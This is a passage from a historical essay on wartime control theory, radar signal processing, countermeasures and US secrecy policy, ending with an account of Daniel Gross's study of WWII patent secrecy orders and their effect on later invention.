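where K is the gain. Suppose an aircraft 2 km away flies across the beam at 100 m per second. The antenna has to turn at 0.05 radian per second to keep up, so an error of 0.05/K has to remain to drive the motor. With K = 5 per second, the antenna points 0.01 radian, or 20 m, behind the aircraft. With K = 50 it points only 2 m behind.

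Designers could not raise the gain without limit, because every correction arrives a little late. Suppose the delay is 0.1 second and the error swings back and forth 2.5 times a second. The motor's lag is a quarter of a cycle and the delay adds another quarter, so each correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the antenna the wrong way. If the gain K is above about 16, the loop is unstable, meaning that each push is larger than the error that caused it and the antenna swings more and more widely.

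Engineers can find out how close a loop is to instability by feeding in smooth oscillations at one frequency after another. They record how much the loop amplifies each one and how far it lags behind. These measurements make up the frequency response. If G is the response of the whole loop at one frequency, written as a complex number (which holds both a size and an angle), then the antenna follows the target's motion in the ratio

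G/(1 + G)

The ratio becomes infinite when G = −1, which means a gain of 1 and a lag of 180 degrees. It is also large near that point, so designers leave a margin. With a gain of 1, the antenna's swing is the same size as the target's at a lag of 120 degrees, 1.9 times as large at 150 degrees, and 5.7 times as large at 170 degrees.

Much of this theory was public before the war. Harry Nyquist of Bell Laboratories published the general stability test in 1932, for telephone amplifiers, and Harold Hazen of MIT published a theory of servos in 1934. But according to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, hardly anyone saw that an amplifier and a servo posed the same problem. Albert Hall of MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, a neighbour of the Rad Lab, applied Nyquist's test to servos in his 1943 thesis. He also devised a way to read the ratio G/(1 + G) from a set of circles drawn over the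 Nyquist plot.

Hall's thesis came out as a restricted report. By then work on control theory was already circulating in secret. OSRD's research committee distributed 294 copies of an earlier MIT paper on servos, by Gordon Brown, to recipients including Chrysler, the atomic bomb project and a maker of shoe machinery. Mindell argues that the committee had in effect taken the subject away from civilian engineers. The committee also brought together telephone engineers, instrument makers and gunnery specialists who had worked separately.

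### The 1947 textbook

Volume 25 of the Series, *Theory of Servomechanisms*, made these methods available to everyone else. Its editors were James, a physicist; Nichols, an engineer from an instrument company; and Phillips, a mathematician. The book starts from the Rad Lab's need for automatic tracking and uses the SCR-584 as a worked example. It covers the design of stable loops, filters for radar signals and ways of dealing with noisy echoes.

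The book also introduced the Nichols chart, named after its second editor. The designer plots the loop's gain in decibels against its lag, and curves printed on the chart show the value of G/(1 + G) at every point. Hall's circles gave the same information, but changing the gain on his plot stretches the whole curve. Decibels are logarithmic, so multiplying the gain on a Nichols chart only moves the curve up or down. An engineer can draw the curve once on tracing paper and slide it until it just clears the dangerous region, which gives the highest safe gain. This saved a lot of work when engineers calculated with slide rules.

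In another chapter, the mathematician Witold Hurewicz worked out when a servo loop is stable if its input arrives as a series of separate readings. A radar servo gets its input this way because the set measures a target only when a pulse returns. Bissell identifies Hurewicz's method as the z-transform in all but name. Engineers now use the z-transform to design digital controllers, which also work from separate readings.

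Mindell calls the book a canonical text that introduced a generation of engineers to the new discipline, and cites Bissell's judgment that it was "perhaps the most influential of all the American publications of the 1940s". American and British engineering societies soon reorganized to include control engineering, conferences on it began in London and New York in the late 1940s, and an international federation followed in 1957.

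A student in 1948 could also have learned the main methods from publications other than volume 25. Bissell describes a burst of papers and textbooks from 1944 onwards in America, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union. Leroy MacColl of Bell Laboratories published a book on servos before the Rad Lab did. Hall published a paper based on his thesis in 1946, and the thesis itself appeared in 1947, when the government declassified it.

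In Germany, Winfried Oppelt, Rudolf Oldenbourg and Hans Sartorius also reached similar conclusions about designing feedback loops, and the last two developed methods for working with separate readings. Arnold Tustin did the same for separate readings in Britain, although he and his colleagues seem not to have known of Nyquist's test until well into the 1940s. Secrecy cannot explain that gap, because the British had access to American secrets and Nyquist's paper was public. The paper had appeared in a telephone company's journal, which few people who built gun mountings would have read.

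### Wiener's report on prediction

Even a perfect tracking radar only shows where an aircraft is now. If a shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, an aircraft flying at 100 m per second will have moved 2 km, so the gunners have to aim at a predicted position. The obvious method is to work out the aircraft's speed from its recent positions and assume it will continue in a straight line.

Noise makes this harder. A radar echo shifts from one part of an aircraft to another, so the measured position jumps about. Suppose two readings one second apart are each wrong by 10 m, in opposite directions. The calculated speed is then wrong by 20 m per second, and the shell misses by 400 m. If the readings are ten seconds apart, the miss falls to 40 m, but only if the pilot has flown straight throughout. Smoothing the data reduces the noise but makes the information older.

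Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, began working on this problem for OSRD's research committee in December 1940 with an engineer, Julian Bigelow. Their first design followed smooth curves well but oscillated violently when the track had a corner. Wiener concluded that no adjustment would fix this, because the more accurately a device followed a smooth path, the more a sudden change disturbed it. He then used statistics to look for the prediction that would do best on average, given how aircraft tracks and noise usually behave.

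"Best" needed an exact definition. Wiener chose the method with the smallest mean squared error, which is the average of

(actual position − predicted position)²

Squaring counts a large error much more heavily than a small one, and it also makes the mathematics manageable. A simple case shows how the idea works. Suppose each reading is the sum of a true value that varies with average power S and noise with average power N. The estimate is the reading multiplied by a weight a. Its mean squared error is

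(1 − a)²S + a²N

The first term is the error from shrinking the true value, and the second is the noise that gets through. The total is smallest when

a = S/(S + N)

If the true value has power S and the noise has power 0.25S, the best weight to give the reading is 0.8. The mean squared error is then 0.20S, compared with 0.25S if the reading is used unchanged. Wiener's theory extends this to a whole record of past readings. Roughly, it gives a large weight to frequencies where the aircraft's motion is stronger than the noise and a small weight to the others. The hardest part was doing this with only past readings, since a gunner can't wait for later data.

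Wiener set out the theory in a report dated 1 February 1942, *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. Readers called it the "Yellow Peril" because of its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. OSRD's research committee issued it for restricted circulation only. The contract for writing it was for $2,000, the smallest the committee's gunnery section ever awarded.

The predictor was disappointing. The theory assumed an endless record of the aircraft's past motion, while a real gun crew had only a few seconds of tracking. Mean squared error was also a poor measure of gunnery, because all shells that burst more than about 10 m from the aircraft are equally useless. On recorded flights, Wiener's method did only slightly better than a much simpler one by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. Wiener objected that two flights were too few for a fair comparison, but the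 committee ended his contract in January 1943.

Wiener's theory was more useful outside gunnery, because it applies to any signal mixed with noise. His superior Warren Weaver predicted in 1944 that the theory of smoothing would be one of the outstanding contributions of the wartime gunnery research. Wiener wrote his report in 1942, but most people who might have used it could not read it until the Technology Press and Wiley published it as a book in 1949.

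Part of the theory was published earlier. Ralph Phillips, the mathematician among the editors of volume 25, had read the report at the Rad Lab and applied it to radar tracking. The volume, published in 1947, contains the main idea in a chapter on designing servos for the smallest mean squared error. In 1950 Lotfi Zadeh and John Ragazzini published a version that needed only a limited stretch of past data, which removed one of the practical objections. Ragazzini had also worked under OSRD contracts during the war and did not have to wait for the book.

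By the time the government made Wiener's report public, he had turned against military research. When a guided-missile researcher asked him for a copy, Wiener refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels".

Secrecy could not keep the central mathematics from the Soviet Union, because the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had already published it. He announced results on predicting random sequences in a short French note in 1939 and gave the full theory in a journal of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1941. A mathematician who read Kolmogorov therefore had the basic theory of prediction before Wiener finished writing his report. Like Wiener, Kolmogorov looked for the linear prediction with the smallest mean squared error, but he worked with separate readings instead of a continuous signal. He did not deal with removing noise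 or building a circuit, so an engineer would have found Wiener's report more useful.

### Detecting a faint echo

A radar has to detect an aircraft before it can track it. The echo arrives mixed with the receiver's own noise, but a filter between the receiver and the screen can let through more of the echo than the noise. In 1943 Dwight North of RCA Laboratories worked out which filter does this best.

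Let s(t) be the shape of the expected echo. The filter multiplies the incoming signal by some weighting w(t) and adds up the result over the length of the pulse. An echo that arrives at the right moment contributes ∫ws dt. If the noise has the same power N₀ in every hertz of bandwidth, it contributes a random amount whose average square is (N₀/2)∫w² dt. The ratio of peak signal power to average noise power is therefore

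(∫ws dt)² / [(N₀/2)∫w² dt]

A standard inequality says that (∫ws dt)² can never be larger than ∫w² dt multiplied by ∫s² dt, and that the two are equal only if w has the same shape as s. The second integral, ∫s² dt, is the energy E of the echo. The best possible ratio is therefore

2E/N₀

and the receiver reaches it by weighting the incoming signal with a copy of the pulse it expects. This is the matched filter. It gives the most weight to the moments when the echo should be strongest and ignores those when there should be no echo at all.

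As an example, take an echo that lasts 1 microsecond and has a power of 4 × 10⁻¹³ watt. Its energy is 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joule. Let N₀ be 4 × 10⁻²⁰ watt per hertz, about ten times the noise that any object at room temperature gives off. Then

2E/N₀ = (2 × 4 × 10⁻¹⁹)/(4 × 10⁻²⁰) = 20

or 13 decibels, since 10 log₁₀ 20 ≈ 13. The peak of the echo stands out clearly. But an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so from an aircraft twice as far away the ratio would be 20/16 = 1.25, and a single pulse would be lost in the noise.

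The formula depends only on the pulse's energy, not its shape. A transmitter that cannot produce a stronger pulse can therefore send a longer one. If the pulse has a suitable pattern, the matched filter compresses its energy into a short spike, so the radar can still measure distance precisely.

### Twenty years for one report

North's work appeared on 25 June 1943 as a classified RCA report, PTR-6C. The *Proceedings of the IEEE*, the main journal of American electrical engineers, reprinted it in July 1963. In *Preface to North paper*, Blake (1963) wrote that this was the report's first appearance in a publication readily available to the profession. He wrote that the report was still a basic reference for current research but was "otherwise unavailable". The government may have declassified the report much earlier, but declassification alone did not make it available in libraries.

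The result itself became public after three years because other people had also found it. David Middleton and his doctoral adviser, John Van Vleck, published it in the *Journal of Applied Physics* in 1946. According to *The ubiquitous matched filter* (2012), their paper grew out of work Middleton had done in 1943. They were comparing how well people detect pulses by watching a screen, listening to a sound or reading a meter, and that comparison led them to the best filter.

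In volume 24 of the Series, *Threshold Signals*, Lawson and Uhlenbeck (1950) asked how weak an echo can be before an observer misses it, a broader question than North's. They described an "ideal observer" who makes as few mistakes as possible by comparing how likely the received signal would be with an echo and without one. This comparison is a way to decide whether the signal contains an echo, whereas North's formula gives the strength of the signal that reaches the observer. They also reported experiments with people watching radar screens.

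Philip Woodward, a British radar theorist, arrived at the same filter by another route at about that time. In *Theory of Radar Information*, he calculated how probable each possible distance was, given what the receiver had picked up. The calculation required multiplying the received signal by a delayed copy of the transmitted pulse, which is what a matched filter does. He credited the filter to Van Vleck and Middleton, and could cite their paper because it was in an ordinary journal.

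The long delay in releasing North's report therefore did limited damage to the theory. It also did little harm to ordinary radar, because a conventional filter of about the right bandwidth comes within 1 decibel of the ideal for a plain pulse. The matched filter became important in the 1950s, when engineers began to use long, patterned signals, and much of that work was secret again.

In 1952, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, George Turin began working with colleagues on hiding messages in signals that looked like noise and recovering them with matched filters. Turin (1983), in his *Citation Classic* essay, recalled that other groups were working on the same problem but that classification "impeded the free flow of information among them". When he moved to Hughes Aircraft in 1956, he found that people there knew little about matched filters. He wrote an internal report in two volumes, one of them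 classified. By 1960 the government had declassified enough for him to publish the first open survey of matched filters. The electronics of the 1950s were also an obstacle, because they could not make the filters well. Turin thought that the technology to do so arrived some twenty years later.

### Dates of release and rediscovery

The differences in speed depended more on who was responsible for publishing the results than on how sensitive they were. Volume 25 described a radar that had been in combat three years earlier, but it came out first because the Rad Lab employed editors and had an agreed procedure for military clearance. Wiener's and North's reports had no such support, and Van Vleck and Middleton wrote their own journal article.

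Scientists elsewhere quickly found the same results, as Stewart's committee had expected, and sometimes found them first. Other people could therefore have an idea long before a particular report on it became public.

| Result | Obtained | Released | Independent discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: frequency response for servos | 1943 | 1946 (paper), 1947 (thesis) | Related methods in wartime Germany |
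| Hurewicz: control from separate readings | By 1945 | 1947 | Oldenbourg and Sartorius in Germany and Tustin in Britain, during the war |
| Wiener: prediction and smoothing | February 1942 | 1949, with the main idea in volume 25 in 1947 | Kolmogorov, published openly in 1941 (prediction only) |
| North: matched filter | June 1943 | July 1963 | Van Vleck and Middleton, published in 1946 |

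## What stayed secret after 1945

The Series explained how to build a radar, but the government was much slower to release what it knew about defeating one. It also kept most nuclear research secret by law. Other wartime records were unavailable to the public for decades, not always for security reasons.

### Radar countermeasures

The Rad Lab's countermeasures group moved to Harvard in 1942 and became the Radio Research Laboratory, led by the Stanford radio engineer Frederick Terman. It developed more than 150 devices for detecting, jamming and misleading enemy radar. *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (Price, 1985) gives its peak staff as 810 and its total budget as $15 million. Its engineers enjoyed jamming MIT's radars, a mile away, from the roof of Harvard's biology building, according to *Harvard Radio Research Lab Developed Countermeasures Against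 Enemy Defenses* (The Harvard Crimson, 1945).

A jammer on an aircraft needs far less power than the radar it opposes, because its signal only has to travel one way. Suppose the radar transmits power P through an antenna that concentrates it by a factor G, and the aircraft reflects as much as an object of area σ. A jammer of power J, transmitting equally in all directions on the radar's frequency, reaches the radar stronger than the echo by the ratio

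4πR²J/(PGσ)

where R is the distance. Take a 100-kilowatt radar with G = 1,000 and an aircraft with σ = 50 square metres. At 20 km, a 10-watt jammer is about ten times as strong as the echo. The advantage shrinks as the aircraft approaches, and at about 6 km the two are equal.

Strips of metal foil were another way to hide an aircraft. A strip half a wavelength long resonates with the radar's waves and returns a strong echo. The German Würzburg radar worked at 560 MHz, so the right length was about 27 cm. A bundle of several thousand strips weighing less than two ounces looked like a bomber on the screen.

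Both methods depend on knowing which frequencies the enemy uses. A radar still works if the enemy has read a textbook about it. But enemies who learn what a jammer can do may change frequency or redesign their radar, which would make the jammer much less useful.

Countermeasures research also exposed weaknesses in American equipment. In one demonstration in New Guinea, a single jammer on an aircraft blinded all six radars controlling the anti-aircraft guns around an important position. The radars' frequencies were all within 1 MHz of one another.

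The radio fuse that had helped the guns shoot down V-1s was a more worrying case. Price recounts that the Germans captured a store of these shells in late 1944, and the Army Air Forces asked its engineers at Wright Field in Ohio for a jammer. The engineers had never heard of the fuse, and the agency that developed it had concluded that nobody could jam it. Within two weeks the engineers had a jammer that set the shells off early. Over about three months, gunners fired some 1,600 live shells close to a bomber carrying it, and the tests showed that jamming could make the shells much less effective. Publishing that result would have shown any future enemy how to protect its aircraft from one of America's best weapons.

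### What the public could read about jamming

The government released its booklet on countermeasures to the press on 29 November 1945. In it, the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy explained how radar gives away its position, how noise hides an echo and why foil works. The board even described Tuba, a jammer in England that was about as powerful as the strongest American broadcasting stations and operated at 500 times their frequency. Price calls the booklet superficial and "mainly self-congratulatory". That is a fair judgment of its account of equipment and tactics, but a radio engineer could have learned the main principles from it. The following March, Radio-Craft's *Anti Radar Equipment* (1946) revealed some details of a Navy jammer, the TDY-2.

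The Harvard laboratory's staff also wrote a technical book, *Very High-Frequency Techniques*, edited by Reich. McGraw-Hill published it in 1947, the year of the first Series volumes. Its two volumes run to 1,057 pages and cover general problems such as designing antennas, transmitters and receivers that work over a wide range of frequencies. The book shows that the laboratory did release significant details of its work, contrary to some accounts, though not about particular jammers or how to use them.

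By a crude measure, the Harvard laboratory published about 1.3 pages for each person on its peak staff, and the Rad Lab about 4. The Joint Board pointed out that countermeasures research was in some ways closer to civilian needs than radar research was. A radar sends short pulses, while a jammer transmits continuously, like a television or FM station. The published book covered the part of the work that broadcasters and telephone companies could use.

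The newest jammers stayed secret. The most elaborate, code-named Elephant, covered wavelengths from about 8 to 12 cm, where the Rad Lab had done much of its work. After the war, the Navy put it on a frigate and tested it against American radars along the east coast. It worked well, but no potentially hostile navy had microwave radar, so the Navy kept the prototype in reserve. Readers everywhere would soon be able to learn from the Series how to build the kind of radar that Elephant could jam.

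Methods of resisting jamming could stay secret even longer. A joint Army and Navy committee compiled a list of them in September 1945. The Naval Research Laboratory printed the list in a confidential document, *Catalog of Antijamming Methods and Devices* (1946). A letter dated August 1998 authorized the catalog's public release.

Price writes that the main details of American electronic warfare remained classified until the 1960s and 1970s. Kuehl (1992), in a history of the Air Force's electronic warfare up to 1955, judges that it had become a decisive part of military operations by the end of the war. Yet American work on countermeasures almost stopped in 1946. The services stored some of the wartime jammers and sold the rest as surplus. So for several years, outsiders could not read the research and the government hardly built on it. The hardware was easier to get, as Harold Ewen found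 when he built his hydrogen receiver.

### Nuclear research

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released a report on the atomic bomb by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report explained nuclear fission (the splitting of heavy atoms), described how the bomb project was organized and outlined several ways to produce the bomb's material. It left out the design of the bomb and much of the chemistry and metallurgy.

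The government's radar pamphlet came out the same week and was less technical, but it began a much larger release. The Smyth Report limited what people could say. In its foreword, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, warned that anyone who disclosed more than the report did without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

Congress made the limit permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their material, or using that material to generate power. Such data stayed restricted unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national security. This reversed the usual procedure, used for radar, in which an official had to decide that a document was secret and the secrecy ended when the reason for it no longer applied.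 Nuclear data was secret from the start, even if no one had reviewed it, and the act made no exception for discoveries made without government money. Truman's order of June 1945 had allowed for a "closed field of information", and the act in effect created one by law.

The Commission still released a good deal. Project scientists under Richard Tolman had recommended in late 1945 that the government publish much of the basic science and medical research. From August 1946 the government also supplied radioactive isotopes to hospitals and laboratories. McGraw-Hill published a *National Nuclear Energy Series*, similar in purpose to the radar books, although some planned volumes stayed classified. Information on reactors came out more slowly. Congress loosened the rules for private companies in 1954, and an international conference in Geneva published many reactor results the next year.

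OSRD's reports went to the Library of Congress after the war, except for those on the bomb project, which were left out because they were still highly classified (Library of Congress, 2020).

### The reports around the Series

Besides the Series, OSRD's research committee produced about seventy volumes of summary technical reports on subjects from rockets to submarine detection. Bush's foreword to Henney's index volume shows that these reports were still limited to authorized readers in February 1953.

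Radar needed only three of the seventy volumes, because the Series contained most of the technical results. Submarine detection took more than twenty. In the secret volume on radar, Bush and Conant wrote that this was because research on undersea warfare was still largely classified and was "of general interest to a more restricted group". The National Defense Research Committee also indexed and microfilmed about 2,000 reports from the radar programme, but only people with access to the summary reports could obtain the films.

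The same volume names one subject left out of the Series for security reasons, a radar-absorbing material called HARP. One way to absorb radar waves is to coat a metal surface with a layer a quarter of a wavelength thick. Waves reflected from the front of the layer and from the metal behind it are then out of step and cancel. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a quarter of a wavelength in air is 7.5 mm, which is thick for a coating on an aircraft. If the material slows the waves by a factor of ten, the layer needs to be only 0.75 mm thick. HARP's developers controlled the electrical and magnetic properties that determine how fast the waves travel through it, and one of its intended uses was radar camouflage.

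Putting HARP in the summary volume also kept the public from reading the volume's history of the Rad Lab and its account of how the laboratory worked with industry. Officials marked the whole book Secret because some chapters were secret, although a notice on it said that other chapters might have a lower classification or none.

Outsiders could also have trouble finding out which reports existed. The *Catalog of OSRD Reports* listed Secret reports in a separate volume, so a reader had to consult both parts for complete information on a subject, and a reader without clearance could not tell what was missing.

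These reports came out gradually. Libraries began receiving declassified OSRD reports in 1946, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *U.S. Office of Scientific Research and Development. OSRD reports*. The Library of Congress has given two dates for the declassification of its collection. Its 2020 account says the collection was declassified and opened in 1966, but its *Technical Reports and Standards* says the library received 35,000 to 40,000 reports and 70 summary volumes in 1960, when the collection was declassified. Either way, some wartime results took 15 to 20 years or more to be released.

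Henry Guerlac's history of wartime radar took even longer to be published. Guerlac, a historian of science, had joined the Rad Lab to write it, and in 1946 the plan was for Little, Brown to publish it with the other OSRD histories. The plan ended because inventors worried about patents. DuBridge wrote in 1953 that there was "no mechanism" for publishing it. For forty years a few libraries held it as loose pages, according to The Scientist, until a commercial publisher and the American Institute of Physics published all 1,255 pages in 1987.

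Little, Brown published Baxter's much shorter history in 1946, so the public still had the general story of radar. It did not have the details of who had done what and when, and those were the details that worried the inventors. The technical volumes were not kept secret because they had gone through a patent review.

### Secrecy returns

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began the following June. American officials now had to plan for Soviet bombers carrying nuclear weapons, and the armed services again asked universities for secret work.

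Some of the people who had published the wartime results led the return to secrecy. George Valley, an MIT physicist who had co-edited two volumes of the Series, ran an Air Force study of air defence. Ridenour, who had edited the whole Series, was by then the Air Force's chief scientist and supported the idea of a new laboratory. MIT started it in 1951 as Project Lincoln. The laboratory's own history dates its founding to 1952, the year it took its present name, MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

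The laboratory's main task was to connect radars to computers that could track bombers and direct fighters toward them. Part of this work was public. Jay Forrester of MIT, whose computer became the basis of the system, had described its magnetic memory in the *Journal of Applied Physics* in January 1951. But George Turin also complained in these years that groups working on matched filters could not share their results.

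Stanford followed a similar path in countermeasures. Terman had returned as dean of engineering and hired several people from the Harvard laboratory. Their early research for the Navy was mostly open. During the Korean War, Stanford added a separate laboratory for classified work, much of it on jamming.

### Why some results came out and others did not

Continuing military value doesn't fully explain what stayed secret, because every air force still needed radar in 1947, when McGraw-Hill was selling instructions for building it. Jamming methods and HARP depended much more than radar did on an enemy not knowing about them. A bomb works just as well against people who understand it, but the United States kept bomb design secret because it did not want anyone else to have one. The Stewart committee's argument that rivals would eventually catch up made sense for radar, but for the bomb even a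 delay of a few years seemed valuable to the government.

What the enemy already knew explains some of the decisions about which countermeasures to keep secret. The government described foil openly in 1945, after the Germans and Japanese had used it themselves, but held back Elephant, which no enemy had encountered. Enemy knowledge explains the later delays less well. German and Japanese radar crews knew a great deal about how American bombers had jammed them, yet the details stayed classified for two decades. By then the likely enemy was the Soviet Union, which had not experienced this jamming.

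The new rivalry did not stop the Series, whose last two technical volumes came out in 1951, during the Korean War. Officers had approved their outlines years earlier, when the government still expected to release most wartime research. The Library of Congress blames the Cold War for the slow declassification of OSRD's other reports. Results that authors had prepared for publication by 1946 thus had a considerable advantage over those still in the files.

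Civilian demand also helped get research released, especially where authors could separate a useful technique from a weapon. Broadcasters could use the Harvard laboratory's antennas without knowing how to jam a radar, and hospitals could use isotopes without knowing how to build a bomb. Nuclear power was harder to separate from weapons, because a reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium for bombs. Companies wanted the reactor information, but most of it stayed restricted until the mid-1950s.

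## What 11,000 secret patent applications show about delay

Estimating how much delay hindered other inventors requires many inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time. The US Patent Office created such a group during the war by issuing secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications and then lifting nearly all of them on one day. A secrecy order suspends an application and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, used these orders to measure the effects of delay in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023).

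### The 1940 law and its reviewers

Congress passed Public Law 700 on 1 July 1940, soon after the fall of France, reviving a programme from the First World War. The law let the Commissioner of Patents keep an invention secret for as long as he thought necessary if its disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". At first, inventors who disobeyed risked only their patent rights. In 1941 Congress added penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and barred inventors from filing American inventions abroad without permission.

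Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and, if they eventually received a patent, sue to be paid for its use. A company that supplied the armed forces might therefore still earn something from a secret invention, while one that sold only to the public usually had to wait.

Each application went to one of 65 examining divisions. If the division's chief examiner thought it concerned national defence, he sent it to a special office, later named the Patent Office War Division. Reviewers there came from the Army and Navy's joint patent board, the War Production Board, OSRD and the Petroleum Administration for War. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the application could help the enemy.

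Any one of four agencies could impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. Paul Stoutenburgh told Vannevar Bush in April 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to play it safe and leave an order in place. OSRD's records list 4,837 orders and note early release for only 311.

The secrecy orders covered roughly one application in 25. In computing and communications, a category that included radar, they covered a quarter to a third of applications from 1942 to 1944. The yearly share peaked at 61 percent in the patent class that covers radar and at 56 percent in the class for radio antennas. Both figures include only applications that eventually became patents.

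### The order of 30 November 1945

On 30 August 1945 Casper Ooms, the new Commissioner of Patents, met with the agencies to discuss ending the secrecy quickly. The War Department's representatives wanted to keep some inventions secret. The group agreed on a general order that would lift all secrecy on 30 November, except where an agency had asked for an exemption by then. This reversed the earlier default, under which an invention stayed secret unless the agencies acted to release it. By the end of the year fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained, most of them on nuclear inventions.

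This was much faster than clearing the Series volume by volume, but publication still took time because the office had to finish examining each application and published nothing until it granted a patent. Secret applications filed in 1941 took an average of 5.2 years to become patents, compared with 2.3 years for those that nobody had reviewed for secrecy. Bell applied for its patents on Ohl's pn junction in 1941 and received them about five years later.

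### Comparing long secrecy with short secrecy

Economists often measure follow-on invention by counting citations, which are a patent's references to earlier patents on closely related inventions. The reviewers had picked out important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. The average patent received 4.6 citations, and secret patents received about 2.5 more than ordinary patents of the same class and year.

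Gross avoided this problem by using the single release date. An application made secret in July 1940 stayed secret for more than five years, but one made secret in June 1945 stayed so for only about five months. Applications filed in 1945 took about four years to examine anyway, so the late orders added almost no delay. If long secrecy does lasting harm, the early secret patents should have done worse than the late ones, relative to open patents from their own time.

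For each filing year y, let G(y) be the percentage of secret patents that at least one later patent cited, minus the same percentage for comparable open patents. The effect of long secrecy is then

G(1945) − G(1940)

If the reviewers always chose inventions that were 5 percentage points more likely than others to earn a citation, that advantage would appear in both gaps, and subtracting one gap from the other would remove it.

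Gross found records of 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project's patents because the 1945 order did not release them. In the table below, the extra wait is for all the other secret patents. The citation gap is between those whose owners had no OSRD contract and patents that the reviewers considered but did not make secret.

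| Year filed | Extra wait for a patent | Citation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 points |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 points |

The gap between secret and open patents changed by 12.9 percentage points between 1940 and 1945, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 21 points. Pooling all patents gives 14 points. The secret patents of 1945 did better than the open ones, as one would expect if the reviewers chose important inventions, but under 1940's standard of secrecy, the secret patents did worse.

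Gross describes the result as "nearly 15%". That fits the 12.9 points if he means a relative increase, since about 86 percent of all these patents received at least one citation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, changed the claim in the headline of its *Fact of the Week* (2019), which describes the 1945 patents as "cited 15 percent more". Gross's estimate is for the chance of receiving any citation. His estimate for the number of citations is much larger, at around 1.7 times as many, but it does not adjust for the type of technology.

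### No measurable loss among OSRD's contractors

For patents owned by OSRD contractors, the corresponding change was −1.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out a loss as large as the one among other owners, but a small loss is still possible. Contractors owned between 60 and 80 percent of the secret patents in the sample, so Gross also found no clear effect for secret patents as a whole.

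One likely reason is that contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. They sometimes or even often received it, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of an early version of the study. The radar programme shared its secrets with manufacturers in this way. But many of the contractors were large companies with big research staffs, such as General Electric and Westinghouse, and might have coped with the delay without sharing. Gross's comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

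The Rad Lab's inventions belonged to the contractors' group. The measured loss therefore applies best to companies and inventors outside the wartime network, who could share their work with few people once the government made it secret.

### A lost generation of inventions

Gross also looked at when the missing citations would have come. Patents filed in 1945 were 23 percentage points more likely than those filed in 1940 to be cited by a patent filed three years later, and 19 points more likely to be cited by one filed four years later, though these estimates are imprecise. At five years the difference was about 10 points and no longer statistically significant, and at twenty years it had disappeared.

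An invention from 1940 was still secret three or four years after filing, so the shortfall in follow-on work came mostly while inventions were secret. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions, as opposed to ideas that were permanently forgotten. Once the old inventions were no longer secret, other inventors used them about as much as they used newer ones.

The estimates show no surge in citations to the long-secret patents from patents filed in the late 1940s, although they are too rough to rule out a modest one. We would expect a surge, making up for citations missed during secrecy, if release had set off a burst of delayed progress. Inventors outside OSRD's network seem instead to have started late and then worked at a normal pace.

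A second measure gives some support. Gross counted how many later patent titles contained words that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. Among owners without OSRD contracts, new words from secret patents of 1940 spread less than those from open patents, but new words from secret patents of 1943 and 1944 spread more. This is a rough check, because fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words in the whole sample came from secret patents.

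### Companies that left the field

Secrecy orders also seem to have changed what companies worked on. Gross compared the share of a company's wartime applications in each field that became secret with whether it patented in that field after the war, allowing for its pre-war record. Among those without OSRD contracts, the estimate implies that a company whose applications in a field had all become secret was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946 to 1950 than one with almost no secret applications. The difference was still about 26 points in 1956 to 1960. For owners with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, it was 67 points just after the war and 40 points in the late 1950s. OSRD contractors showed no clear change.

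Nearly all the orders had ended by 1946, so it is not obvious why the effect lasted. Gross suggests that companies that had hired people and built equipment for a new field would have found it expensive to switch back. Some may also have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. He thinks this is less likely, because large companies should then have reacted most, but small ones did. The effect on small owners is also the hardest to judge. An owner whose only wartime application was made secret counts as 100 percent affected, but an owner who patents so rarely might have stopped anyway.

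Companies had reasons to resent the orders. Bush reported that OSRD's contractors feared foreign companies would reach the world market ahead of them. National Cash Register, an American maker of business machines, stood to lose its rights in Britain unless it pursued a patent application there, which the American secrecy order forbade.

To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that were new to patent titles during the war. Forty-five of the terms had first appeared in a secret patent.

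| Catalogue | Terms from secret patents | Other new terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 of 45 (4%) | 40 of 527 (8%) |
| 1944 | 0 of 45 | 50 of 527 (9%) |
| 1946 | 1 of 45 (2%) | 59 of 527 (11%) |
| 1949 | 3 of 45 (7%) | 61 of 527 (12%) |
| 1955–56 | 6 of 45 (13%) | 81 of 527 (15%) |

The terms from secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues and had nearly caught up by the mid-1950s. This fits a delay of several years in bringing products to market, but the evidence is only a few words, since at the usual rate just four or five of the 45 terms would have appeared in the 1946 catalogue. Most of the effect came from terms in other companies' patents, so Du Pont may have been unable to license or sell those inventions.

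### Whether the orders kept secrets

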